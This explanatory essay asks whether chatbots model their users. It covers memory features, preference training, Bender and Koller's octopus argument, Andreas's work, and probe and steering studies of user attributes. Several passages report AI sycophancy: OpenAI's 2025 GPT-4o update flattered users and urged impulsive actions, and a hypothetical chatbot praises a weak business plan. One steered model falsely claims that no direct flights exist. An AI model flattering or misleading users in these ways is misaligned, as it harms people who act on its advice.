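# Whether language models model their readers: user modelling in conversation, stored user data, and training on human preference

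## Three ways a reply can come to fit its reader

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a product that a company builds around one. People who use chatbots often find that the replies suit them, perhaps because the explanation comes at the right level, the tone matches their mood, or the advice agrees with what they had already half decided. People disagree about whether this means that the model has some picture of the person it is answering. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because a reply can suit its reader for three separate reasons. The model may infer something about the user from the conversation. The product may have stored notes about the user from earlier conversations and supplied them to the model. Or training on other people's judgements of other replies may have shaped how the model answers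 everyone.

### From predicting text to answering questions

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model predicts the next token from the tokens so far and repeats this to produce a whole text (Lambert 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* uses the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___" to illustrate how a model learns this. The model's guesses are largely random early in training and improve after practice on millions of sentences, though "right", "around" and "back" all remain plausible. A single reply is weak evidence of anything, because the choice among plausible words involves some randomness and the same question can get different answers.

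Training changes the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns input into predictions. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data word for word. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, therefore simplifies slightly when it describes the result of training as learned patterns with no retained copies of the text. Lin also points out that the weights stay fixed during ordinary use, so nothing a user types into a chat changes them during the conversation.

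The context does vary. It is all the text the model receives for one reply: the company's hidden instructions, the conversation so far, and any notes or documents that the product adds. As the model processes a context, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. The weights are roughly like the wiring of a pocket calculator, and the activations are like the figures that pass through it during one sum. Everyone who uses a given model shares the same weights, but the model computes new activations for each context.

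In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) call a model a "base model" if it has been through only the first phase of training, in which it learns to continue documents. Developers can get a crude chatbot out of a base model by laying out the input as a dialogue, with the user's message in the human's turn and the assistant's turn left for the model to complete. In an example on a University of New Mexico teaching page, two versions of Ministral-3-8B receive the message "I'm feeling overwhelmed with work. What should I do?" The base version, without the dialogue layout, treats the message as text to continue, while the version with further training behaves like an assistant.

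That further training is called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's process. OpenAI first trains the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the company updates the weights to make higher-rated responses more likely. Some of the signals concern whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. Lin argues that post-training changes the model itself rather than adding a surface layer, since the updates alter the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills.

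### One weak plan, three possible causes of praise

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot late at night. She means to put her savings into a bakery, she has barely slept for a week, and she asks whether the plan is good. The plan is not particularly good, because her figures leave out the rent and the street already has two bakeries. The chatbot calls the plan thoughtful and inspiring and encourages her to trust herself.

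This reply fits her in that it says what she hoped to read, but it does not serve her. Researchers use the word sycophancy for endorsing or flattering the user when accuracy or sound judgement calls for something else. The word describes what is wrong with the reply but does not explain where the praise came from.

The praise may have come from her wording. She mentioned the lost sleep, she hedged, and she phrased her question as if hoping for a yes. The model may compute from such cues, in its activations, something that amounts to "this person wants reassurance", and the praise may depend on that. This is in-context user modelling, which means inferring properties of the user from the context and letting them affect the reply, with no change to the weights. "Inferring" here doesn't imply awareness. Marks and colleagues give a reason to think that text prediction could produce this ability.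 In a story they show, completed by a base model, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. They argue that continuing such a story well requires modelling what the characters believe and want. The story can't show whether a model does anything similar for a real user.

Alternatively, the product has a memory feature, and a note from an earlier conversation records that she dislikes criticism. The product inserts this stored note into the context before the model processes tonight's message. The note would be there even if she had sent the same plan cheerfully, with no sign of nerves.

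Alternatively, the reply may be warm because of the model's post-training, not because of anything about her. The company used preference optimisation, which changes the model's weights so that replies people rate highly become more likely. People who compared replies tended to prefer the warm ones, so the model now praises everyone who submits a business plan, whether or not they are sleepless.

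Lin distinguishes three kinds of memory in such products: parametric memory in the weights, contextual memory in the current input, and external memory in logs, profiles and databases. The three causes of praise correspond fairly well to these.

| | In-context user modelling | Stored user record | Preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose information? | The user's, from the current context | The user's, mostly from earlier conversations or settings | The raters', from their judgements of replies |
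| When does it enter? | While the model processes the context | When the product adds the record to the context | During post-training, before the conversation begins |
| Where is it? | In the activations; the cues themselves are in the context | In storage outside the model, with a copy in the context when the product uses it | In the weights |
| How long does it last? | As long as the cues remain in the context | Until the user or the company removes it, or it expires | Until the company retrains or replaces the model |
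| This person or people in general? | This person | This person | People in general |
| Who can inspect or delete it? | The user can reread the conversation and start a new one; examining activations takes access to the model's internals | The company, and the user as far as the product allows | The company can test and retrain the model; a user cannot edit the weights behind a hosted chatbot |

These three ways sometimes overlap, because a stored note may have begun as an inference. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of ChatGPT logs, traces 7,051 memory updates and attributes only 4.64% of them to a direct command from the user. The system extracted the rest automatically. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) compares such entries with what users had actually typed. One stored "belief" it gives as an example is that a user relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because doctors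 are hard to reach and money is short. That reads more like an observer's summary than like anything a person would ask a chatbot to remember. So the note about the bakery owner's dislike of criticism might be based on one bad-tempered evening in March, and it would still be stored after that evening.

Notes reach the model as text, just as her message does, and the model may draw further conclusions from them. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised chatbots affect people over time, tries to exclude such inferences. It gave the model summaries of earlier conversations or descriptions based on questionnaires, and instructed it not to speculate about the participants beyond that information. The study limits its findings to stated attributes and leaves inferred ones to future work. That seems appropriately cautious, though the instruction doesn't guarantee that a participant's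 phrasing had no effect on the replies.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's early assessment attributed the problem to a combination of changes. One was in preference optimisation, where the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had also seen memory make the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A user who received excessive praise could not have told from the reply alone whether preference optimisation or memory was responsible.

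### The reader writes first, and somebody else does the rating

In a chatbot conversation, the person who will read the next reply has just written the message it answers. Anything the model infers about the writer of that message, such as her expertise or how nervous she is, is therefore also information about its next reader. This makes in-context user modelling possible without a separate mechanism for modelling readers. The ability to infer what sort of person wrote a text would be enough, and that ability also helps a model predict how the text continues.

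It would not always be enough. If the bakery owner pastes in an email from her accountant, the context contains two people's words, but only she will read the reply. If she asks for a letter to the bank, the letter's reader will be a loan officer who has written nothing in the conversation.

The rater is usually someone other than the reader. Anthropic, which makes Claude, states in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers through data work platforms for tasks that include preference selection. A rater comparing two answers about a stranger's bakery has no savings at stake and will probably never learn how the business did.

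Sometimes users do the rating, as they did with their clicks before the GPT-4o update. Suppose the bakery owner gave a thumbs-up to a flattering answer last year. If OpenAI trained on it, her click was pooled with many others, and its effect, presumably tiny, fell on everyone who used the resulting model. It would not have served as a note about her. OpenAI says it uses training data to develop a model's capabilities and not to build profiles of individuals. This is the company's account of its own purposes, but the way pooled ratings work supports it, since they push the weights towards whatever raters tended to like.

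### What follows when people run the three together

Training on ratings can make a model pleasing to many people without giving it information about any of them, so it is a common mistake to infer that a model knows you because it was trained to please you. In *ChatGPT will happily write you a thinly disguised horoscope*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) tried a then-popular prompt that asked ChatGPT to tell him something about himself that he might not know. Its memory held a handful of notes, mostly about his software projects. ChatGPT replied with a paragraph about his blend of efficiency and creativity, crediting him with tools both "technically robust and unexpectedly resourceful". Willison attributed the reply's appeal to the Barnum effect, people's tendency to accept vague descriptions that would suit almost anyone as accurate descriptions of themselves. The notes had supplied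 the subject matter, but the compliments would have suited most programmers. This is one man's experiment, but anyone can repeat it, and Willison advises reading the stored notes first.

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a well-fitting reply that the system must be tracking the reader. A single anxious message can contain enough to shape a reply, even on a new account with memory switched off. The suspicion is understandable given how people imagine these systems. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reports a US survey in which 45% of respondents thought a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, while 28% correctly chose the description about guessing the next words. Regular users did no better, at 27%. Someone who pictures a database will naturally take a well-fitting answer as a sign that there is a file on her. There may be one, since companies can keep logs and profiles,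 but the fit of the reply is poor evidence for it.

People also confuse memory with training. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China about ChatGPT's memory. Some thought it worked by further training the model on their chats, and worried that their data would stay in the model permanently. Others thought it lasted only for one dialogue window. Eighteen interviews are too few to show how common either belief is, but both exist, including among people with engineering degrees.

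The standard corrections are now partly out of date. In *Training is not the same as chatting*, Willison (2024) wrote that ChatGPT does not directly learn from and memorise everything users type. That is still true of the model's weights during a conversation, although OpenAI lists information from users among its sources for developing later models and lets them opt out. But in April 2025 ChatGPT's memory became able to draw on all of a user's past chats, as Willison (2025) recounts in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*. This made "it doesn't remember what you said" bad advice for anyone with that feature switched on.

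These mistakes lead people to the wrong remedy. If the bakery owner opts out of having her chats used for training, the note about criticism remains stored, and if she deletes the note, the model still has its trained tendency to praise business plans. Some of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed open a new chat to start fresh. This removes the old conversation from the context, but if memory is on, the product can add the note to the new chat.

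## The argument that a language model has no model of its reader

A well-known argument, older than ChatGPT, holds that a language model can have no picture of its reader at all. This makes in-context user modelling more contentious than the other two topics, since nobody disputes that companies keep notes about users or that training on ratings changes a model. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) wrote that a language model's text is not based on "any model of the reader's state of mind". Their phrase "stochastic parrot" describes a system that strings words together according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning.

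### Why the data and the machine might rule it out

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language model has no model of its reader as part of explaining why machine text seems coherent. When two people talk, the paper argues, they share some common ground and know that they share it. Each wants to convey something and models what the other is thinking. Readers do some of this even when the writer is absent. Someone who picks up a stranger's letter forms a rough idea of who wrote it and what the writer expected a reader to know. People can't easily switch this habit off, so they apply it to machine text too. When asked about a Russian mercenary group, OpenAI's GPT-3 could produce a fluent career history of its leader, and the paper attributes the apparent coherence to the person reading. If this is right, a bakery owner who feels that a chatbot understands her is supplying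 all the understanding herself.

They give two reasons why a language model can't have a model of its reader. One is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This is literally true of the models they had in mind, which learned from documents and took part in no conversations during training. But many of those documents record other people sharing thoughts with a listener, and in a forum thread the listener's answer often comes next. So the reason works only if a system can't learn about listeners from conversations it took no part in, which needs its own argument. The reason also fits today's chatbots less well, because in post-training people judge the model's own replies. A click on the better of two answers is a limited reaction, but it carries information about how somebody received a text.

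The other reason is that the machine can't share thoughts with a listener. This could mean that it has no thoughts to share, which may well be true, but could also be true of a machine that tracked its users' doubts and wishes in great detail. Or it could mean that the machine can't work out what a listener thinks, which just restates the conclusion. Neither reading adds much support, so the argument depends mostly on its claim about the training data.

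### The octopus on the cable

The linguists Bender and Koller (2020) had already supplied the missing argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They start by separating form from meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, pixels or mouth movements. A communicative intent is what a speaker is trying to achieve with the words, such as getting somebody to open a window. Meaning is the relation between form and communicative intent, which they write as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. To understand an expression is to get from e to i.

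Understanding what a speaker means usually takes more than knowing the dictionary definitions of the words. Bender and Koller borrow the example of a photographer who asks somebody to "do a Napoleon". The listener has to work out that he wants her to tuck a hand inside her coat, and she does this partly by guessing at his state of mind. On this account, modelling the other person is part of understanding language.

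They argue that a system that learns only by predicting text can't learn meaning, however much text it gets, because it observes only expressions, and expressions alone don't reveal which intents they go with.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and linked by a telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well because the replies only need to be coherent. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice,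 and the octopus has nothing useful to send. Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

The catapult reply is very close to the one the bakery owner received. It pleases its reader, and the octopus could produce it without any idea of her. The thought experiment is most persuasive in showing that a reply's fit with its reader is poor evidence of a model of that reader, because statistics and the reader's generous interpretation can together produce the fit.

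The thought experiment is less persuasive about what the octopus could learn. Bender and Koller hold that nobody can reconstruct intents from forms alone without some way to develop and test hypotheses about those intents. This is a serious problem for learning about coconuts, but less so for learning about A's moods and wishes, because those affect what she types next. If the octopus treats A as frightened, it should expect short messages and repeated pleas, and it can check whether they arrive. It would still not know what fear is like or what a bear is, but it could learn to tell whether A wants advice or praise, which matters a good deal to the reply.

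Bender and Koller also appeal to how children learn. In one study they cite, toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned words from someone attending to the same object as they were, but not from a speaker behind a screen. This is good evidence about toddlers, but it doesn't show that a very different kind of learner, with vastly more text, has to learn the same way.

### Whether the argument still covers chatbots

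Bender has kept to the distinction since chatbots became popular, and used it in her 2023 talk *ChatGP-why* to explain why language models don't "understand". Critics object that the systems have changed. The blogger Gyges points out in *Polly Wants a Better Argument* that leading models since GPT-4 have trained on images as well as text, and that reinforcement learning has added signals such as whether code passes its tests and how people rate an answer. Bender and Koller do accept that a learner could acquire some meaning from text plus "grounding" data, which connects words to something outside language. Their examples include records of conversations annotated with whether the exchange succeeded, or with the listener's eye movements.

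Gyges is right about the scope of Bender and Koller's argument. They define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text, and no major chatbot now fits that definition. But most of the new grounding can't settle whether a system models its reader. A million captioned photographs might teach a model what a coconut is without teaching it anything about how A will take criticism of her catapult. Gyges also cites a 2023 paper by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, who asked an early GPT-4, supposedly trained only on text, how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It proposed laying the eggs in a three-by-three grid on the book. Bubeck later debated Bender on whether chatbots understand, as the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* describes. GPT-4's answer is a fair challenge to the claim that these systems have no model of the world, but the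 claim about readers needs different evidence. Human ratings are more relevant, although they mostly record how raters took a reply, not how its eventual reader did.

### Why predicting a text rewards guessing who wrote it

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) gives the main reason to think that even a system trained only on text might learn about people. He claims that models, while predicting text, sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the writer and of other people mentioned in the text. He also claims that these representations then affect what the model writes, much as a person's beliefs and intentions affect what that person writes.

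He starts with how people produce text. A writer has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and produces words. Training data contain only the words. But the writer's beliefs influence the whole document, so its early sentences help predict the later ones. Suppose a document begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model needs some estimate of what else someone with that belief would believe.

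Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe a different set, and type O authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten statements by a single author, without labelling the author's type. He trained a small neural network to predict 10,000 of these articles. An article by a type A author is consistent even though the encyclopedia as a whole is not, so the network can predict later statements better if it infers the author's type from earlier ones.

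We can calculate how much the text reveals about its author if we assume that the two sets are equally large and share no statements. A type A author always draws from set A, and a type O author draws from it half the time. After one statement from set A, the odds are two to one in favour of type A over type O. Each further statement from the set doubles them, so after five they are 32 to 1. An ideal guesser with five statements would name the right type about 98% of the time, erring only when a type O author drew all five from one set. Andreas trained a simple classifier to read the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth position, and it also scored 98%. On these assumptions, the network had picked up nearly everything the text revealed about its author.

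When he then set the network's starting state to the average for type A articles, it produced type A statements 89% of the time. So the network was using the information as well as holding it.

Andreas describes a similar result from 2017 with real text, which is messier. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without their star ratings. One unit in the network predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review's rating was good or bad, and forcing that unit high or low controlled whether the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews. This weakens the inference that Bender, Gebru and colleagues draw from training data. The network developed a fairly good stand-in for the missing ratings because a reviewer's attitude helps to predict the reviewer's words.

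Andreas also gives an example involving goals. Researchers asked a model questions that people on the internet often answer wrongly. When they told it that the answers came from a Professor Smith, who wanted to be truthful and had deliberated carefully, the share of truthful answers rose from roughly 38% to 58%. With a preface full of conspiracy theories, the share fell below 20%. Neither preface contained facts that would help with the questions, so the difference came from the sort of author each implied. Even with the Professor Smith preface, about 42% of the answers were wrong, and Andreas describes all these results as narrow slices of belief and intention that are useful for particular tasks. The systems tested are also now old. Still, the results show that a network trained on form alone can represent something about the person behind the text.

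In their persona selection account, Marks and colleagues extend Andreas's idea to modern chatbots. They compare the base model to an author who must model characters psychologically, and give the example of a web forum, where predicting the next post means simulating the participants' goals, personalities and writing styles. They also point to evidence that post-training leaves much of this in place, since internal features identified in a base model typically work in its post-trained version too. However, their account is mainly about the Assistant, the character whose lines the chatbot produces, and they give much less attention to how the model represents the user.

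### Whether a model of the writer is a model of the reader

A chatbot's user both writes and reads, but having information about her is different from modelling her as a reader. Modelling her as a reader would involve some expectation of how she will take what she is about to read. The artificial encyclopedia can't show whether a language model forms such expectations, because its authors list their beliefs for nobody in particular, and even a perfect predictor of their articles would learn nothing about audiences.

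Ordinary writing is different because people write for someone. Andreas defines a communicative intention partly as wanting the information to make another agent do something. In the story that Marks and colleagues use, David's lukewarm reference for Linda only makes sense because he expects an employer to infer more than the letter says. To predict such a letter well, a model has to allow for what David expects the employer to conclude. People also explain things differently to children and to lawyers, so text contains many traces of its intended readers, and training a model to predict text rewards it for learning them. The model learns the writer's picture of the reader, which may be wrong, as it would be if David had misjudged the employer.

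A language model could also learn about readers from recorded conversations. In a forum thread, a reader's reaction comes after the message, so training rewards a base model for predicting how people respond to what they have just read. But the model makes that prediction once the message is complete, and being able to do so doesn't necessarily mean it uses the reaction it expects to choose what to write.

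Post-training may also distort such predictions, so a chatbot may predict its user's behaviour differently from its base model. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in the user's turn that offered it either a harmless dice problem or the task of writing a script for poisoning a city's water, depending on a coin flip. The message broke off just before the result of the flip. The model completed it with the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the result that led to the poisoning script 1% of the time. Across many variants of the test, its base model typically gave the two results about even odds. The Assistant's trained preferences had influenced the model's prediction of what the user would write.

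### What evidence could settle

Gyges also objects that evidence has shown the parrot claim to be false, and that no evidence could show it to be false, because Bender and Koller define meaning as a link to something outside language and then observe that the training data contain only language. These two objections are hard to reconcile, but both can be right if they apply to different claims, and the denial that a model represents its reader does contain two claims.

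The empirical claim is that nothing inside a language model both represents the reader's state of mind and affects the text. Researchers can test this by looking for such a representation in the activations, by changing it to see whether the reply changes, and by checking whether the model's behaviour depends on what the reader knows. Because Bender, Gebru and colleagues denied that there was "any" such model, one solid example would refute them. Failing to find one would be weaker evidence in their favour, since the researchers might have looked in the wrong place.

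The conceptual claim is that nothing inside a system could count as a model of a reader unless the system had communicative intents. On this view, even activations that closely track a user's doubts would not be enough. Arguments about the word "model" therefore bear on the claim more than experiments do. Andreas credits language models with beliefs only in the sense in which a robot's mapping system has them. The robot's map is a model of the building even though the robot doesn't intend to tell anyone about it. It is hard to see why a representation of a reader's doubts should have to meet a higher standard.

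In a footnote, Bender, Gebru and colleagues offer a different test. To distinguish communicative intent from a developer's steering of a system towards a style or topic, they suggest asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. This is a sensible question to ask about a company whose chatbot has encouraged someone to spend her savings. But accountability depends on law and institutions, so examining a model's activations could not reveal it.

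The 2021 paper is probably best read as making the empirical claim, at least in part, because it lists the model of the reader and communicative intent as two separate things that are missing. A purely conceptual claim would also be less useful, because it would be compatible with a chatbot that detects the bakery owner's anxiety and gives her the answer she is hoping for, as long as this isn't called modelling. There is still reason to be careful with the word "modelling". In an interview article about the parrot metaphor, Bender, Costello and colleagues discuss how careless anthropomorphism can hide harms, and a phrase like "it knows how you feel" could easily suggest concern for the user where there is none.

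Much of the remaining disagreement is about what a system must do to count as having "a model of its reader". Five conditions, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, make this question more precise. None of them requires communicative intent, so a defender of the conceptual claim could accept that a system meets all five without giving up that claim.

1. Information about the user is present in the activations. Researchers can check this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from them. By itself this is a low bar. If the bakery owner types that she hasn't slept, a probe may find little more than a trace of her words.
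2. The information affects the reply. A model might hold it and never use it. Testing this means changing the information inside the model while leaving her message alone, as Andreas did with the state of his small network.
3. The information concerns what the user believes and wants, and not only demographic facts such as age or sex. A model that guessed the bakery owner's age from her spelling would have a profile of her. To represent something of her state of mind, it would need to register that she thinks her figures are complete, or that she is hoping for a yes.
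4. It updates as the user reveals more. If her next message says that she would rather hear bad news now than go bankrupt in a year, the representation should change, and the reply with it. One that stays fixed after her opening message is closer to a stereotype.
5. The model uses it to anticipate how the reply will be taken. The missing rent might come as news to her, or she might have left it out because her aunt owns the building. A model that meets this condition would reflect some expectation about which is the case before it produces the sentence about rent, and would word the sentence differently depending on the answer. False-belief tests, which ask what a person with mistaken information will think or do, examine part of this ability, usually with characters in a story instead of the person reading.

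## What a model infers about its user from the conversation

At a minimum, a language model that models its reader must hold some information about the user in its activations. Researchers first looked for evidence of this in the models' outputs, by showing them a piece of writing and asking who had written it. The answers were often right.

The 2024 blog post *Language Models Model Us* tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on passages of about 300 words from essays that people had written for the dating site OKCupid. GPT-3.5 correctly identified the writer's gender 86% of the time, their ethnicity 82% of the time, and whether they had a college education 79% of the time. A baseline using only the frequency of each answer scored about 50%, 60% and 56%. GPT-3.5 did badly on sexual orientation, scoring 67% against a baseline of 93%, because nearly all the writers were straight and it too often labelled them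 as something else. Obvious clues explain little of the result for gender, since dropping profiles with words that revealed it lowered accuracy only from 90% to 88%. Accuracy on gender was still 80% for student essays about set topics.

The same post describes an earlier paper, *Beyond Memorization* (2023), in which Staab and colleagues ran similar tests on Reddit posts and compared the models' guesses with what human investigators could find out. Larger models were consistently better at guessing.

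These experiments show that a model can profile a writer when asked to, but the bakery owner didn't ask for a profile. A model might infer her likely age or education only on request, in which case the inference would play no part in an ordinary reply about her business plan. To find out whether a model makes such inferences unasked, researchers have to look at its activations.

### How a linear probe works

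A model processes text in a series of layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, the list has 5,120 numbers. Nobody can tell by looking at these numbers whether they contain anything about the user.

To train a probe, researchers need conversations in which they already know the answer, such as whether the user is an older adult. They run each conversation through the model and record the list of numbers at one token and one layer. They then fit a weight for each number. The probe multiplies every number by its weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

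p = σ(θ · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the list of activations and θ is the list of weights. With only two activations, 1.5 and 0.5, and weights of 2 and −1, the total would be 2.5 and the probability about 0.92. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only the probe's weights until the probability is high for older adults and low for everyone else. The researchers then test the probe on conversations they held back from training.

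Researchers deliberately use a simple probe. A large neural network could compute the user's age from traces of the text in the activations, so its success would be little evidence about the language model. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum, so if it succeeds, the activations already hold the attribute in an easily readable form. The linear probe's weights also define a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers can push the activations along that direction and see what happens to the reply.

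### Reading and changing the user in Llama-2-Chat

The best-known study of this kind is *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers looked for four user attributes in Llama-2-Chat-13B: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They couldn't find real conversations labelled with these attributes, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat generate them. Typically, they requested a conversation between an assistant and, for example, a male user, and added "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." This produced 13,900 conversations, averaging 7.5 turns. To check the labels, they had GPT-4 guess the attributes from the conversations. Its guesses matched the intended label 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. It could rarely determine education unless the user stated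 it.

Chen and colleagues trained two sets of probes. For the "reading probes", they added an unfinished sentence after the user's last message, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations at its final token. These probes were right 98% of the time for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status. But the added sentence in effect asks the model about the user, so these results share some of the weakness of the dating-profile experiment. The "control probes" avoid this because they use the activations at the end of the user's own message. They were right 96%, 91%, 93% and 95% of the time, in the same order. If the probes really detect a user model, the language model forms it without being asked about the user.

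Probe accuracy generally rose in later layers, and Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text. That inference seems weak to me as a general rule of probing. A final token starts with almost no information about the rest of the conversation and acquires it layer by layer, so accuracy would rise even if the model were only gathering revealing words.

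Chen and colleagues then used the probes to steer the chatbot's answers. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question, pushing the activations towards opposite ends of the attribute, and asked GPT-4 which answer went with which kind of user. With the control probes, GPT-4 matched the answers correctly for 28 to 30 of the 30 questions, depending on the attribute, whereas random guessing would be right about half the time. The reading probes were slightly better at reading the attributes but steered less well, with 24 to 28 correct matches. When asked about flights to Hawaii, the chatbot had at first suggested both direct and connecting ones. After they pushed the activations towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

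They also built these probes into a chat interface called TalkTuner. A panel beside the conversation shows the current reading for each attribute with a confidence percentage. Each reading starts at "unknown". A user can pin an attribute, for instance by setting gender to male, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer while being steered toward that value. The nineteen people who tried it generally liked seeing the readings, which helped them notice biased answers and gave them a greater sense of control.

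The trial was also a small test on real people. According to the summary in *Language Models Model Us*, average accuracy across the attributes rose from about 55% to 80% as the conversations went on. The 80% is hard to interpret because all 19 participants had a degree and at least 17 were between 18 and 34, so a panel that always showed "adult" and "college" would have been right about age and education for almost everyone. The participants could also see the readings, which may have changed how they wrote.

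### What counting words can do

The probe accuracies seem weaker as evidence when compared with how well a system with no user model does on the same conversations. Garg (2026), an independent researcher, made this comparison in the preprint *How High Is 0.6?*. He trained a classifier on the text of the role-played conversations, using only how often certain words, pairs of words and short runs of characters appeared, and giving rarer ones more weight. The classifier had no access to Llama's activations.

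The word-count classifier did about as well as the probes. The table gives each method's accuracy. The last column is for a harder test, in which Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those written by Llama-2-Chat.

| Attribute | Always guessing the most common category | Reading probe | Control probe | Word counts | Word counts, tested on the other model's conversations |
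|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | No data |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Every reading probe scores within the margin of error of the word counts, and every control probe scores below them. The word counts do equally well with the user's turns alone, so the clues are in what the invented users wrote. The drop in the last column suggests that some of those clues are writing patterns of the model that generated the conversation and are unrelated to the attribute.

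Garg calls the score that simple features of the input can reach the "floor", and the best score anyone could reach from the full input the "ceiling". He measures a probe by how much of the gap between them it covers:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The gap between the floor of 0.98 and the ceiling of 1 is only 0.02, so a difference of one percentage point, which could easily be chance, would move U by half. Garg therefore advises comparing the raw scores here, and they show no clear advantage for the probes.

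His method doesn't reject every probe. He also applied it to a study of whether models represent the truth of a statement. That study trained probes on comparisons between numbers and tested them on Spanish–English translations. A classifier that had learned only the wording of the number comparisons scored 0.49 on the translations, which is about chance. The probes scored 0.97, so they were detecting something other than the wording.

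Garg concludes that the published accuracies for user attributes neither establish a user model nor rule one out. The role-play instructions ensured that each attribute would show in the text, so a model with a rich picture of its user and a model that only tracked telltale words would both get nearly everything right. Because the simpler method already scores 0.98, the accuracies can't distinguish between the two.

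A better test would use conversations that a reader can understand correctly but that word counts would misclassify. Suppose a user mentions that she was in her first year of school when the Berlin Wall fell. A classifier that counts words might label her a child because of the phrase "first year of school", while a reader who knows the date would put her in her early forties. If a probe trained on ordinary conversations got cases like this right, the result would be hard to explain by vocabulary.

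### How far the Reddit and steering results answer the criticism

By then, Chen, Wu and colleagues had published a follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?* (2025), that partly provides such a test. They reported directions for the same four attributes in several open models, but acknowledged that confounding variables make the analysis delicate. Their most relevant result comes from Reddit comments by real people who had stated their gender. Probes trained only on the role-played conversations identified the writer's gender 89.5% of the time.

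This result is harder to explain by quirks of the role-play, because the Reddit users weren't told to display their gender. It is also well above the 76% that Garg's word-count classifier scored for gender when trained on one model's conversations and tested on another's. But the two scores come from different texts, and some Reddit comments may make the writer's gender very easy to guess. The poster reporting the result gives no word-count score for the same comments. It would be simple to train Garg's classifier on the role-played conversations and test it on those comments, and a low score would considerably strengthen the case for a user model.

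Garg's comparison tests whether activations contain more than the wording gives away, but he says it doesn't test whether a model uses what they contain. Steering does test this, at least partly. If the directions had no connection to how the model produces text, pushing along them shouldn't reliably make answers fit one kind of user over another. In the follow-up, Chen and colleagues repeated the steering on 120 requests and found that it had the same effects as telling the model about the user directly. When they gradually raised the represented socioeconomic status, the chatbot suggested increasingly expensive items.

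The steering results are good evidence that these directions affect the reply, but it is less clear that they represent an attribute of the *user*. In the role-played data, poor users presumably talk about tight budgets and rich users about expensive purchases. The direction separating them could therefore represent the topic of saving money, and pushing along it would still produce cheaper suggestions. In the 2024 experiments, Chen and colleagues also applied a strong push across ten layers throughout the answer, which may take the activations outside their normal range.

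### Names, jobs and neighbours

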